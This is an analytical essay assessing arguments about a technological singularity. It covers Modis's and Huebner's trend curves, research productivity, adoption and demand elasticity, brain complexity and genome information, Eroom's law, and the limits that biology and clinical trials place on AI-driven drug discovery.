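The exponential curve implied infinite change by about 2022. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis checked the forecasts he had made in 2002 against twenty years of new data. He found none of the three milestones that should have appeared by then, and took this as confirmation that there will be no singularity. The missing milestones count against that exponential, but they give much weaker support to the bell-shaped curve, which did not predict a milestone until 2033.

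Modis initially suggested that AI might form part of the 2033 milestone, together with robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) uses a new list of 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI, and forecasts the next for 2050–2052. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) dates the AI milestone to 2023, ten years before the milestone on his older curve.

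Modis concludes that change is at or near its peak, but his dates do not yet show a decline. The last five intervals between milestones on his new list are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. As he notes, they are shrinking less dramatically than before, but the most recent is still the shortest. The constants he gives for his curve imply an interval of about 27 years after AI and then one of about 35, so the milestones would not start to spread out until the one due in about 2085. The decline he forecasts comes from his choice of a bell-shaped curve, which must fall after it rises.

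Modis acknowledges that choosing milestones is subjective. In 2012 he admitted that one of his timelines consisted of his own guesses, and he raised the same doubt about memory that Schmidhuber had. If memory explains the crowding of recent milestones, it undermines his curve as well as Kurzweil's.

### One S-curve after another

Kurzweil's reply to the ceiling argument is that a new technology takes over when an old one levels off. Suppose each technology doubles performance ten times in twenty years and then stops. Three in a row give thirty doublings in sixty years, so growth continues at the same average pace even though each technology reaches its ceiling. But if each successor delivers only half as many doublings as the one before, the total is 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, which never exceeds twenty. The reply therefore holds only if successors keep arriving and do not get much weaker.

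Modis answers that a series of small S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which also levels off. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italians built their railways in three waves. Both processes had obvious limits, because there are only so many stable elements and a country needs only so much track. Nobody has identified a comparable limit for technology as a whole.

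He does suggest a way to detect the larger curve. In his model, the small S-curves last longest near the middle of the large one, so shortening product life cycles indicate that a technology is nearing its limit. Windows XP had the longest life of Microsoft's operating systems. Its successor Vista lasted 57% as long, and Modis expected Windows 7 to last 53% as long, from which he estimated that Windows technology was between 69% and 80% exhausted. Someone who believes in acceleration would interpret the same dates as faster progress, since new versions were arriving sooner. An observer would have to measure how much each version improved on the last to decide between the two interpretations.

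### Counting innovations per person

The physicist Jonathan Huebner placed the peak of innovation much earlier, in the nineteenth century. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), he counted 7,198 important events in science and technology since the Dark Ages, using a list compiled by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans, and divided the number in each year by world population. He then fitted a bell-shaped curve, adjusted for population growth, which peaked in 1873. From the area under the curve, he estimated that technology had reached 85% of its economic limit in 2004 and would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038.

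Huebner defines the economic limit as the point beyond which further technology costs more than it is worth. For example, digging a canal across the United States from coast to coast is physically possible, but nobody could afford it. He expected people to reach the economic limit before any physical one.

His second measure was the number of patents the United States granted to its own residents each year, divided by the country's population. It peaked in 1916 and then declined overall, with a noticeable rise in the 1990s. This measure avoids one weakness of the first, which used world population. World population includes many people in poor countries who have had little opportunity to invent anything, and if their share grows, innovation per head falls even if nobody has become less inventive.

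The most serious problem is that Huebner measures innovation per person, which can fall even while technology advances faster. He says that the twentieth century produced more innovations than the nineteenth, but that population grew by a larger factor. If innovations double while population quadruples, the average person innovates half as much, but the world still gets new technology twice as fast. Huebner's measure may show that inventing has become harder, but it does not show that technology has slowed down.

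His estimate of the limit is weaker still, because a bell-shaped curve has a finite area whatever data it is fitted to. The estimate also depends on what the compilers of the list thought important. Huebner accepts that their criteria were subjective, but argues that a list is useful if the compilers applied the same criteria throughout. Where they did not, he thinks they favoured recent times, for instance by listing 37 space shuttle missions as separate events. The list could also undercount recent inventions, because compilers may not yet know which ones will matter. A later list could test his curve, which falls to three important events per billion people in 2024, or about 24 worldwide that year.

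Skeptic's *The Waning of Scientific Innovation* describes a more recent and much larger analysis, published in *Nature*, of 3.9 million patents and 45 million academic articles. According to that analysis, innovation has fallen by at least 90% since the Second World War. But an average over all papers has the same weakness as an average over all people. It can fall because minor papers have multiplied, even if the number of major discoveries has not dropped.

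### Ideas that get harder to find

Economists have measured the difficulty of invention more directly. In a 2020 paper, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared research results with the effort that went into them, a ratio they call research productivity. Their best-known example is Moore's law. Thorstad reports their finding that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving only because the industry devoted far more labour and capital to them.

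He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The first fish are easy to catch, and those that remain are deeper and warier. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Hanson's 1998 objection, that computers had become much faster without much increase in the rate of progress, fits the same pattern.

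Thorstad argues that supporters of the intelligence explosion have not provided the evidence that such an extraordinary claim requires, though he does not claim that an explosion is physically impossible. Rising difficulty might hardly matter over the first few improvements, but even a small effect would become very large if it compounded over many rounds. He adds that a single bottleneck, such as a training run that faster thinking cannot shorten, could delay the whole process.

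He also doubts that better computers bring proportionate gains in intelligence. Neil Thompson and colleagues found that in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil, performance had improved only linearly while the computing power used had grown exponentially. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. The argument is less conclusive than it sounds, because a linear gain in chess ratings is an exponential gain in the odds of winning.

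The usual reply is that machines could increase research effort faster than ideas get harder to find. Thorstad answers that machines would not remove the difficulty, because it lies in the problem, not the researcher. That is true of the fishing effect, but other causes of falling productivity depend on the researcher. NBER's *Great Inventions Come Later in Life* reports a study by Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones) in which the average age at which people made great discoveries rose by five or six years per century. One likely reason is that newcomers have more to learn before they reach the frontier. Thorstad concedes that machines excel at handling large amounts of knowledge, so this burden might largely disappear.

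Bloom and colleagues' figures also support the opposing view, that progress could accelerate. If transistor numbers doubled every two years, an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity over 43 years means that each doubling took about 14% more research effort than the one before. The number of human researchers cannot grow at that rate forever. But if chips could do the research, and every doubling of transistors doubled the number of machine researchers, each doubling would raise research effort by 100%, when the next one required only 14% more. The 14% figure corresponds to a β of about a fifth of λ in Jones's research equation, well within the range where growth accelerates.

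This calculation assumes that research labour is the only scarce input and that twice as many transistors do twice as much research. Thorstad's bottlenecks count against the first assumption, since new chip factories cost billions of dollars and take time to build, and Thompson's results count against the second. So rising difficulty does not rule out an explosion, but supporters still have to show that machine researchers can overcome that difficulty.

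Evidence from AI research is mixed. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has cost more. They concluded that ideas in the field are probably getting harder to find. But METR examined unpublished data from the AI company Anthropic and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the recent acceleration in the company's progress, perhaps 80%. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that machines are so persistent that they can make many easy discoveries people have missed.

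### Invention and adoption

Even rapid invention changes little until people use the results. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. They treat inventing new methods, building useful products and spreading those products through the economy as separate stages. They expect the last stage to take decades because people and organisations have to change how they work.

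The writer Sebastian Mallaby takes a middle position in an interview in *FP! Week In Review #41*. He thinks frontier AI is advancing extremely fast, but that companies will take a while to reorganise around it. AI already helps a great deal with writing code and is beginning to help in law and call centres. He recalls that people predicted many years ago that driverless taxis would be everywhere.

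The economist John Quiggin noticed a similar gap twenty years earlier. In *Singularity draft review*, which he posted as John Q in 2005, he described waiting six weeks for Kurzweil's book to reach him from America, as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for a steamship, even though anyone online could download many other books in minutes. A reader named Tom T. commented that the delay was legal, not technological, since a local publisher or a licence for downloads would have solved the problem. His point supports the argument about adoption, because institutions held up the book when the technology to deliver it already existed.

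Slow adoption is a strong objection to forecasts of sudden economic change, but a weaker one to forecasts of an intelligence explosion, which could take place inside a few AI companies before most other firms had adopted AI. Those companies still need money for computers, however, and much of that money depends on customers.

Quiggin's review, which he reprinted in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*, contains an argument about those customers. It depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. If the elasticity is 1, a small percentage fall in price brings an equal percentage rise in the quantity bought, so total spending stays the same. As computing gets cheaper, spending rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

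Suppose that the price of computing halves every two years, so that after twenty years it has fallen by a factor of 1,024:

| Elasticity of demand | Computing bought after 20 years | Spending on computing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 256 times as much | A quarter of the original |
| 1 | 1,024 times as much | Unchanged |
| 1.2 | 4,096 times as much | 4 times the original |
| 1.5 | 32,768 times as much | 32 times the original |

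If the elasticity is below 1, computing eventually becomes almost free and contributes less and less to economic growth, however fast it improves. Modis expects something like this. He thinks people will stop wanting more computing power, just as they stopped wanting thinner pocket calculators. If the elasticity is above 1, computing takes over a growing share of the economy, and that share then improves at the pace of Moore's law. Quiggin gives the example of communications, which went from improving 4 or 5% a year to about 70% when it became digital. At 70% a year, output would grow fourteen-fold in five years.

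Only an elasticity very close to 1 gives the steady growth of recent decades, a balance Quiggin calls a knife-edge. He suggested that it might last because, in problems such as weather forecasting, each further step in accuracy takes a multiple of the computing power used for the step before. Even a thousandfold fall in the price of computing therefore brings only modest improvements.

The same argument therefore allows for stagnation, steady growth or an explosion, depending on the elasticity, which economists can estimate. In 2005 Quiggin thought it was slightly above 1. He was not convinced that the singularity was near, but he would not rule out unprecedented growth and thought even a small chance of it was worth planning for. In November 2026 he applied the question to AI in *The singularity and the knife-edge*. He found it a bit more plausible that AI will transform some fields, such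 as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unaffected. Companies would then lose most of the money they have invested in data centres. He added that nobody can tell for sure.

### What would count against the sceptics

A ceiling on progress rules out a dramatic acceleration only if it is low enough. In a comment on Quiggin's 2005 review, Tyler Emerson cited the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that the laws of physics would allow a one-kilogram computer to perform about 10⁵⁰ operations per second. The fastest computer that Japan was then planning would have performed 10¹⁶. Engineers may never come close to Lloyd's limit, and Huebner's economic limit could be far lower. But even a fourteen-fold increase, the most that Modis allows, would be dramatic if it applied to the speed of research. Forethought's forecast of a century of progress in a decade requires only a tenfold increase.

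Anyone who relies on a ceiling should therefore state its height in advance, in a definite unit. Under the logistic law, the percentage growth rate should have fallen to half its original value by the time the quantity reaches half the ceiling. If the quantity is still growing at the original rate at that point, the stated ceiling is wrong. For Modis's milestones, the test would be whether another advance on the scale of the internet or AI arrives well before 2050. Several compilers would have to agree beforehand on what qualifies, or he and his critics could each choose a list that suits them.

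Chips improved steadily for decades while research productivity fell, so falling productivity would not confirm the sceptics' case. If AI progress sped up over several doublings while spending on human researchers and computing power grew no faster than before, that would be evidence against the sceptics, because it would mean that the machines' own contribution was more than offsetting the growing difficulty of the work.

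The argument from adoption would fail if productivity began to rise much faster in industries far from computing, such as construction, transport and health care. The economist William Nordhaus has devised tests of this kind for the whole economy. Quiggin's version can be tested by tracking the share of total spending that goes to computing, including AI. If that share kept rising for years while the price of computing fell, and the rise came from customers' payments rather than speculative investment, demand would be elastic enough for the explosive outcome that he considers less likely.

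## How biology limits or speeds technological change

Biology enters the argument about a singularity in several unrelated ways. Kurzweil treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution, so he expects an acceleration that began billions of years ago to continue. Paul Allen and Mark Greaves thought the brain's complexity would hold back machine intelligence. Others accept that machines may become very intelligent, but expect tests on cells, animals and patients to delay whatever the machines invent. These claims need separate evidence, because an AI could surpass every human researcher even if nobody understood the brain, and still have to wait years for the result of a drug trial.

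### Is technology a continuation of evolution?

Kurzweil's *One Half an Argument*, published by Edge in 2001, is a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who had written that evolution remained very slow even though it produced sex. Kurzweil answered with his law of accelerating returns, which he applies to life as well as to machines. He counts technology as evolution because evolution produced the species that creates it. By his dates, the first steps of life took billions of years, the main animal body plans tens of millions, and the emergence of *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands. The first steps in technology then took tens of thousands of years, and the World Wide Web only a few.

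Natural selection and engineering work very differently. Natural selection acts on existing organisms, whose genes vary by chance, and the genes of those that leave more offspring become more common. Every intermediate form has to survive and reproduce, and each trial takes a generation. An engineer can start from a goal, reject designs on paper, borrow a part from an unrelated machine and tolerate a prototype that doesn't work. Human bodies have changed little compared with tools since agriculture began about 11,000 years ago, or about 440 generations of 25 years.

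A switch from one process to another can look like acceleration even if neither process accelerates. Suppose natural selection produces one major advance every 100 million years, and then people appear and produce one every thousand years. The wait between advances falls by a factor of 100,000. Extrapolating from that fall would predict another, even though nothing in the example would cause one. So even a plot of perfectly chosen milestones could not prove that life and technology follow a common law.

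Lanier also remarked that evolution "missed the wheel". Kurzweil replied that evolution produced a species that made wheels, and so indirectly produced many of them. But if everything people make counts as a product of evolution, no failure of natural selection can count against his claim. Kurzweil classified wheels as evolutionary without showing that the mechanism that produces wings also produces wheels.

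Kurzweil gave another defence of his law in a 2011 reply to Allen, which *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints at length. Allen had objected that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law. Kurzweil compared it to thermodynamics, in which nobody can predict the path of one particle but the gas as a whole behaves very predictably. Likewise, he argued, single projects are unpredictable but the overall price and capacity of computing follow a smooth path. This reasonably explains how a trend can be steadier than its parts. But Kurzweil's computing series covers five technologies and has happened only once, whereas a litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules that obey the same laws at all times, and physicists can repeat the experiment whenever they like.

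Without the link to evolution, Kurzweil still has his century of computing data and the feedback behind it. But he loses the main reason to think the acceleration will continue if the people, money or methods behind it change, which is that a record of billions of years makes it look like a law of nature.

### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published in MIT Technology Review in October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Allen and computer scientist Greaves argued that a singularity would not come by about 2045, when Kurzweil expected it, though they did not claim it was impossible. They argued that faster hardware would only run existing software faster, and that software as intelligent as a person would first require a scientific understanding of human cognition. Researchers had barely begun to acquire that understanding.

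They called the main obstacle the "complexity brake". In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons, so understanding its structure gets harder as they learn more. A complete scan would not solve the problem. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reports their comparison with a bird, whose flight could not be simulated from a full diagram of its anatomy alone, because a programmer would also need to know how the parts work together.

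The complexity brake differs from the rising research effort per new idea that economists measure, because the goal seems to move away. Suppose that neuroscientists know 100 important facts about the brain and think there are 1,000 in all. If they double their knowledge to 200 facts but learn in the process that there are at least 4,000, their estimate of the share they know falls from 10% to at most 5%.

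In *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"*, Loeb (2015) uses astronomy to illustrate how discoveries can make a goal recede even as technology advances. Engineers went from propeller planes to jets to rockets that left the solar system. Meanwhile, astronomers discovered billions of other galaxies, so the edge of the known universe receded much faster than anyone could travel towards it. Loeb, a biomedical engineer, thinks neuroscientists have likewise been "moving the goalposts of real intelligence". They now regard a single neuron as vastly more complex than a transistor.

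Researchers found the brain more complicated than they had expected because their early estimates were too low. Nobody knows how many more such corrections are to come, so the complexity brake is a good reason to distrust any date for understanding the brain. It doesn't show that the work will never end, and it matters only if building intelligent machines requires that understanding.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks the argument into premises and identifies three ways to get the software: understand the brain, duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves had to show that none of the three would succeed by 2045. AI Impacts concludes that they gave too little support for anyone to judge, because they called progress slow without measuring its speed or how much work remained.

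Journalists reported in 2010 that Kurzweil expected people to reverse-engineer the brain by 2020. He replied that he meant its basic principles of operation, and within about two decades. The biologist P. Z. Myers objected that the date made no difference, because Kurzweil had no measure of how much researchers knew, how much they needed to know or how fast they were learning it. The neurologist Steven Novella, in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), added that "basic" is vague enough for someone to claim success at any point.

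Novella also explained why Kurzweil's favourite precedent, the Human Genome Project, might mislead. Sequencing began slowly and then finished early, because the machines improved exponentially and the last tenth of the genome was no harder to read than the first. He thought that understanding the brain was more like speech recognition, in which each further gain in accuracy seemed to take many times more effort than the one before. But neural networks trained on far more recorded speech later cut the error rate sharply, so the difficulty came from the methods of the time rather than the problem itself.

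### How much information does the genome contain?

Kurzweil also argued that the brain's design must be much simpler than the brain appears, because the genome contains it. Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, attacks the calculation, which runs as follows:

1. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record, so the genome holds 6 billion bits, or roughly 800 million bytes.
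2. Much of it is repetition. Compressed without loss, it comes to about 50 million bytes.
3. About half of that concerns the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes.
4. At 25 bytes a line, this equals a million lines of computer code.

Kurzweil put the size of the compressed genome at 23 million bytes in his reply to Lanier and at 30 to 100 million in 2006, in answer to Kelly. The difference hardly affects the argument, because the adult brain has about 100 trillion connections, and he estimated that describing those alone would take a million times more information than the genome contains. He concluded that the genome must specify processes that start with much randomness and then organise themselves, and that most of the brain's structure is repetition. The cerebellum, for example, repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times.

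Myers replied that the genome is the data and the program is the organism's development, in which billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. He gave the example of RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that Kurzweil's scheme would reduce to about 12 bytes. Biologists could not work out what RHEB does from those bytes, so they had to change the activity of one protein at a time and measure what happened to the others.

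After Kurzweil protested that he had never proposed to build a brain from the genome, Myers (2010) offered a second comparison in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*. The number of transistors in a processor does not limit the complexity of the operating systems and games that run on it, and a perfect copy of the processor does not include the games. Novella made a similar point about development. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself, and a child must see with both eyes to develop depth vision. He thought it made no sense to speak, as Kurzweil had, of a brain "prior to" its interaction with the environment.

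Kurzweil replied that experience and learning add a lot of information, but that AI systems can learn too. This is a fair answer to the comparison with games, which resemble what a brain learns more than how it is built. His calculation puts an upper limit on the information a child inherits through DNA, but not on how hard that information is to find or use.

Something can have a short description that is very hard to find. A program of a few lines can print a billion digits of pi, so in one sense the digits contain very little information. But someone who had only the digits, and had never heard of circles, might search for a very long time before finding the program. Similarly, if the brain's design fits into 25 million bytes, or 200 million bits, knowing that a design of that length works is little help in finding it, because the number of possible designs has about 60 million digits.

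The genome produces a brain only inside a living cell, which already contains the machinery to read it, and in a body that obeys the laws of chemistry. A programmer who wanted to grow a simulated brain from simulated DNA would have to reproduce the cell, the body and their chemistry too, which could take enormous computing power however short the genome's code is.

Software can sometimes predict the result of a biological process without simulating the process. In 2010 Myers listed protein folding, or predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, among the steps that nobody had solved. The AI system AlphaFold has since predicted the shapes of most known proteins by learning from shapes measured in experiments, without simulating each step of the folding. But Myers also correctly predicted that no computer would derive a complete description of an unknown protein's functions by 2020. A protein's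 shape is only part of that description, and AlphaFold could learn to predict shapes because biologists had spent decades collecting examples.

### Brain maps, and machines that do not copy brains

Researchers now have much better maps of brains. In 2024 an international consortium published the wiring of a whole adult fruit fly brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, which contains more than 200,000 cells and about 500 million connections. The images of that sample take up 1.6 petabytes. A human brain has more than a million times the sample's volume, so its images at the same resolution would fill about two billion one-terabyte drives. As of 2026, nobody has mapped even a whole mouse brain in this detail.

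A map of the brain's wiring also does not explain how the brain works, a point Allen and Greaves made using the example of a bird. Biologists published the wiring of a roundworm with 302 neurons in 1986, and they still cannot predict its behaviour from the wiring diagram alone. This counts against Cannon's (2011) argument in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. A simulation requires data on how strongly each connection acts and how it changes, and scans so far have mostly recorded where the connections are. Kurzweil himself rejected simulating a whole brain from the bottom up without understanding what its parts do.

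Cannon's broader claim, that a singularity does not require anyone to understand the brain, has held up much better. Kurzweil conceded in 2011 that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain performs similar functions, and that is even more true now. Language models consist of artificial neurons far simpler than biological ones, and engineers train them largely by adjusting billions of numbers until the models predict text well. These models write software and solve hard mathematical problems, although neuroscientists cannot explain in detail how people do either.

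Kokotajlo argues in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* that evolution tends to produce complicated, efficient designs even where a simple, wasteful one would serve human purposes as well. Engineers built aeroplanes long before anyone could build a bird, and aeroplanes use far more fuel but carry far more weight. He concludes that the brain's complexity and mystery are almost no evidence that AI is hard to build. Loeb accepted part of this argument in 2015. He expected dense networks of "1950s style neurons" to make whole professions obsolete, but not to match biological intelligence.

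Language models can do a good deal of intellectual work without a prior science of cognition, which undermines a premise that Allen and Greaves needed. Their success also undermines Kurzweil's plan to create the software by reverse-engineering hundreds of brain regions and combining their methods. Some neuroscientists now hope to use AI to understand the brain. In an article from The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* collection, nine experts discuss training large models on vast amounts of neural data as a way to cope with the brain's complexity. The complexity brake still applies to projects that depend on understanding the brain, such as copying a person's mind into a computer or curing dementia.

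### Many separate moments

The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe extended the complexity argument from the brain to science in general. He told Big Think that every science periodically reaches a threshold that is supposed to clarify everything, but that crossing it reveals unforeseen complexities. Physicists once expected to find a grand unified theory, but instead they discovered dark matter and began to disagree about string theory. Wolpe called this "complexity fallout". He expected it to prevent fields from converging on a single event and instead produce a complex set of moments in which things change in many ways.

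HuffPost's *Hogwash About the Singularity Is Here* reported in 2010 that the cost of sequencing DNA had fallen very fast for two decades, while the ability to predict a person's traits from the sequence had improved only modestly. Most traits depend on interactions among many genes and with the environment. If there are 20,000 genes, there are about 200 million possible pairs and more than a trillion possible sets of three. New treatments also brought new problems. An artificial hormone for anaemia may speed up some cancers, and an antibody that works well against rheumatoid arthritis makes patients more vulnerable to infection.

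Wolpe's argument is stronger as an account of science than as a limit on technology, because a discovery can be useful long before anyone has dealt with the questions it raises. Doctors gave penicillin to millions of patients in the 1940s, about twenty years before biochemists worked out how it stops bacteria from building their cell walls. The argument also concerns convergence more than speed. Separate changes in medicine, energy and computing could still follow each other too quickly for people to adjust. For Wolpe to be right about timing as well, the fields would have to keep meeting obstacles at different times, even if the same machines were working on all of them.

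### Eroom's law

Drug research, one of Thorstad's examples of ideas getting harder to find, became less productive even though its tools improved. A 2012 paper by Jack Scannell and colleagues, summarised in Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*, found that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending had halved roughly every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, which is "Moore" spelt backwards. Over sixty years, that rate gives about a hundredfold fall, which matches the inflation-adjusted figure Scannell reports in an essay for the OECD. Over the same period, many research tools gained efficiency as fast as computer chips did, and DNA sequencing improved even faster.

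Such gains should have made drugs much cheaper to discover if the tools had been what held research back, so something else must have been the limit. The 2012 paper suggests several causes, some of which have little to do with biology. A new drug has to improve on older ones, many of which are now cheap and effective. Regulators have become more cautious, companies have tended to add staff and money without much discipline, and researchers have relied too much on screening huge numbers of molecules against a single target.

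Eroom's law describes a fall in the number of new drugs per dollar of research spending, so it does not show that fewer drugs reach patients each year. Scannell and other colleagues reported in 2020 that productivity had stopped falling in about 2010 and then begun to recover. The record is good evidence against the assumption that exponential improvement in research tools brings exponential growth in cures, but it is not good evidence that the cost of developing a drug must keep doubling.

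### What intelligence cannot hurry

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs Anthropic, tries to work out how much very intelligent AI would help. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs in millions of copies and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He rejects both the idea that it would transform the world in seconds or days and the idea that it would add very little.

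His method comes from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a project that has run out of something other than intelligence gains little from more intelligence. He lists five things that could run short or get in the way:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
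- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** In a chaotic system, even a much better computer can see only slightly further ahead.
- **Human constraints.** These include laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
- **Physical laws.** No machine can send a signal faster than light.

Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits in time, for example by developing laboratory methods that replace animal experiments. He predicts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. His main argument is that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in biology. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that the discoveries depend more on skill than on long experiments. Many could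 also have come earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

The CRISPR example shows that a lack of insight can limit progress, though hindsight makes the example look stronger than it is. In the 1980s, CRISPR was one of many unexplained features of bacteria. Human or AI researchers would also have had to test similar clues that led nowhere, and it is hard to count how many there were. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* adds that biology lacks the high-quality datasets an AI doing this research would need to learn from.

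Human trials limit how quickly a drug programme can finish, much as a fixed training run limits how quickly a round of AI development can finish. If a programme takes ten years and six of those are human trials, faster thinking can shorten only the other four.

| Other work | Human trials | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6 years | 10 years | None |
| 10 times faster | 6 years | 6.4 years | 1.6 times |
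| Instant | 6 years | 6 years | 1.7 times |
| Instant | 3 years | 3 years | 3.3 times |
| Instant | 1 year | 1 year | 10 times |

Making the work outside trials instantaneous would save little more time than making it ten times faster. To speed up the whole process tenfold, the trials would have to take no more than one year in total.

But the calculation applies to a single programme. If ten times as many drugs entered trials every year, ten times as many results would come out six years later, and medicine would advance much faster even though no drug arrived sooner after its discovery. Amodei thinks most of the major discoveries in biology are independent, so many teams can work on them in parallel. But five six-year trials, each designed from the results of the one before, would still take thirty years, however many machines were available.

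### Which delays are biology and which are regulation

Amodei later suggested in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that better drugs could shorten clinical trials to about a year. *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (Teslo, 2026) argues that he confused a trial's chance of success with its length. About 10% of the drugs that enter human trials succeed. If AI raised that to 50%, a hundred candidates would yield fifty approved drugs instead of ten, but each could still take six years.

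Osteoporosis, which weakens older people's bones, is her main example. Rats lose bone after their ovaries are removed, much as women do after the menopause. Tests on these rats predict the effects of drugs so well that almost 84% of large final-stage osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with about 58% across all diseases. Yet only two drugs remain in late development. The final-stage trials enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion.

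These trials are long because fractures are rare. A hypothetical trial might give a new drug to 6,000 people and a placebo to another 6,000. If 1% of the placebo group have a fracture each year and the drug prevents a third of fractures, there should be about 60 fractures in the placebo group and 40 in the drug group after one year. That difference is only twice its typical random variation. After three years there should be about 180 and 120, and the difference is about three and a half times its random variation. Greater intelligence would not make the fractures happen sooner. The company could instead enrol three times as many people for one year, but this would cost more and would miss any harm that appears only in the third year.

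Covid-19 vaccines show how quickly a vaccine can be tested and authorised when conditions are favourable. Moderna finalised its vaccine's design in two days in January 2020, and the United States authorised it in December, after testing that took more than a hundred times as long as the design. Infections were so common that a trial with 30,000 volunteers produced a result within a few months. Governments also paid for manufacturing in advance, and regulators reviewed data as they arrived.

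Part of the delay comes from rules that governments could change. In the United States, a company usually has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it first gives a drug to people, and an ethics board also reviews the plan. In Australia, an ethics committee approves most early trials and the company only notifies the regulator, which can still stop an unsafe study. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that Australian sites start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast. That estimate covers only the time to start a trial, not the time patients must then be followed.

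| Cause of delay | Kind | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits and side effects take time to appear | Biology | An early marker that predicts them |
| Fractures, strokes or deaths are rare | Biology and statistics | More patients, at greater cost |
| Recruiting patients and opening sites | Organisation | Better matching of patients to trials |
| Permission to begin | Regulation | Notification, as in Australia |
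| Official acceptance of a new marker | Science and regulation | Shared trial data and a clearer procedure |

Early markers could save the most time in diseases that progress slowly. A trial might measure bone density instead of waiting for fractures. Teslo reports that the effort to get regulators to accept this marker took 12 years, and she blames scattered data, weak funding and an opaque procedure more than a lack of scientific ability. Markers also affect where companies invest. The FDA accepts short-term markers in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers but only about half of those for solid tumours, and a 2015 study found that blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money.

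Regulators have good reason to be careful with markers. In the 1980s doctors gave heart patients certain drugs because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which can precede sudden death. But a large trial found more deaths among patients who took the drugs than among those who took a placebo. A marker therefore has to be validated in slow trials before it can replace them.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

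Rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs, is one of the best tests so far of AI in drug design. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. In June 2025, researchers published results in *Nature Medicine* from 71 patients in China. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air than before, while those on a placebo could breathe out about 20 millilitres less. The result is encouraging but tentative, since each of the four groups had fewer than twenty patients. Insilico has said it took about 18 months to go from choosing the protein to having a candidate drug. Human testing, which began in 2021, had already taken twice as long when the results were published, and the largest trials were still to come.

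Other candidates have failed in the usual way. In May 2025 Recursion dropped a treatment for malformed blood vessels in the brain because longer follow-up did not confirm early hints of a benefit. The company had found the treatment by using machine learning to analyse images of cells. In 2024 Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had passed the first stage of human trials, which mainly tests safety, compared with an industry average of somewhat more than half. In the second stage, which tests whether a drug works, 4 of 10 had succeeded, about the usual rate. The numbers are small, but they suggest that AI had become better at designing safe molecules than at choosing biological targets that would help patients.

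Automation has gone furthest where experiments are quick. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that the model GPT-5 had designed experiments for a robotic laboratory, which tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making proteins outside living cells. Six rounds of experiments cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. The reactions take hours and don't require growing cells, observing animals or recruiting patients, so the model could use the results of one round to design the next within days.

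Teslo thinks the shortage of human data will hold back even the design of drugs. Most AI systems for drug design learn from cells in dishes and from animals, which predict human responses imperfectly, and better data can come only from trials in people. She therefore wants governments to make small, early trials much quicker and more common, because researchers learn from them how a drug behaves in the body. If AI is overcoming the biological limits, and not just adding to the drugs waiting to be tested, the time from a drug's first human dose to its approval should fall for slow diseases such as osteoporosis and dementia as well as for fast-moving cancers.

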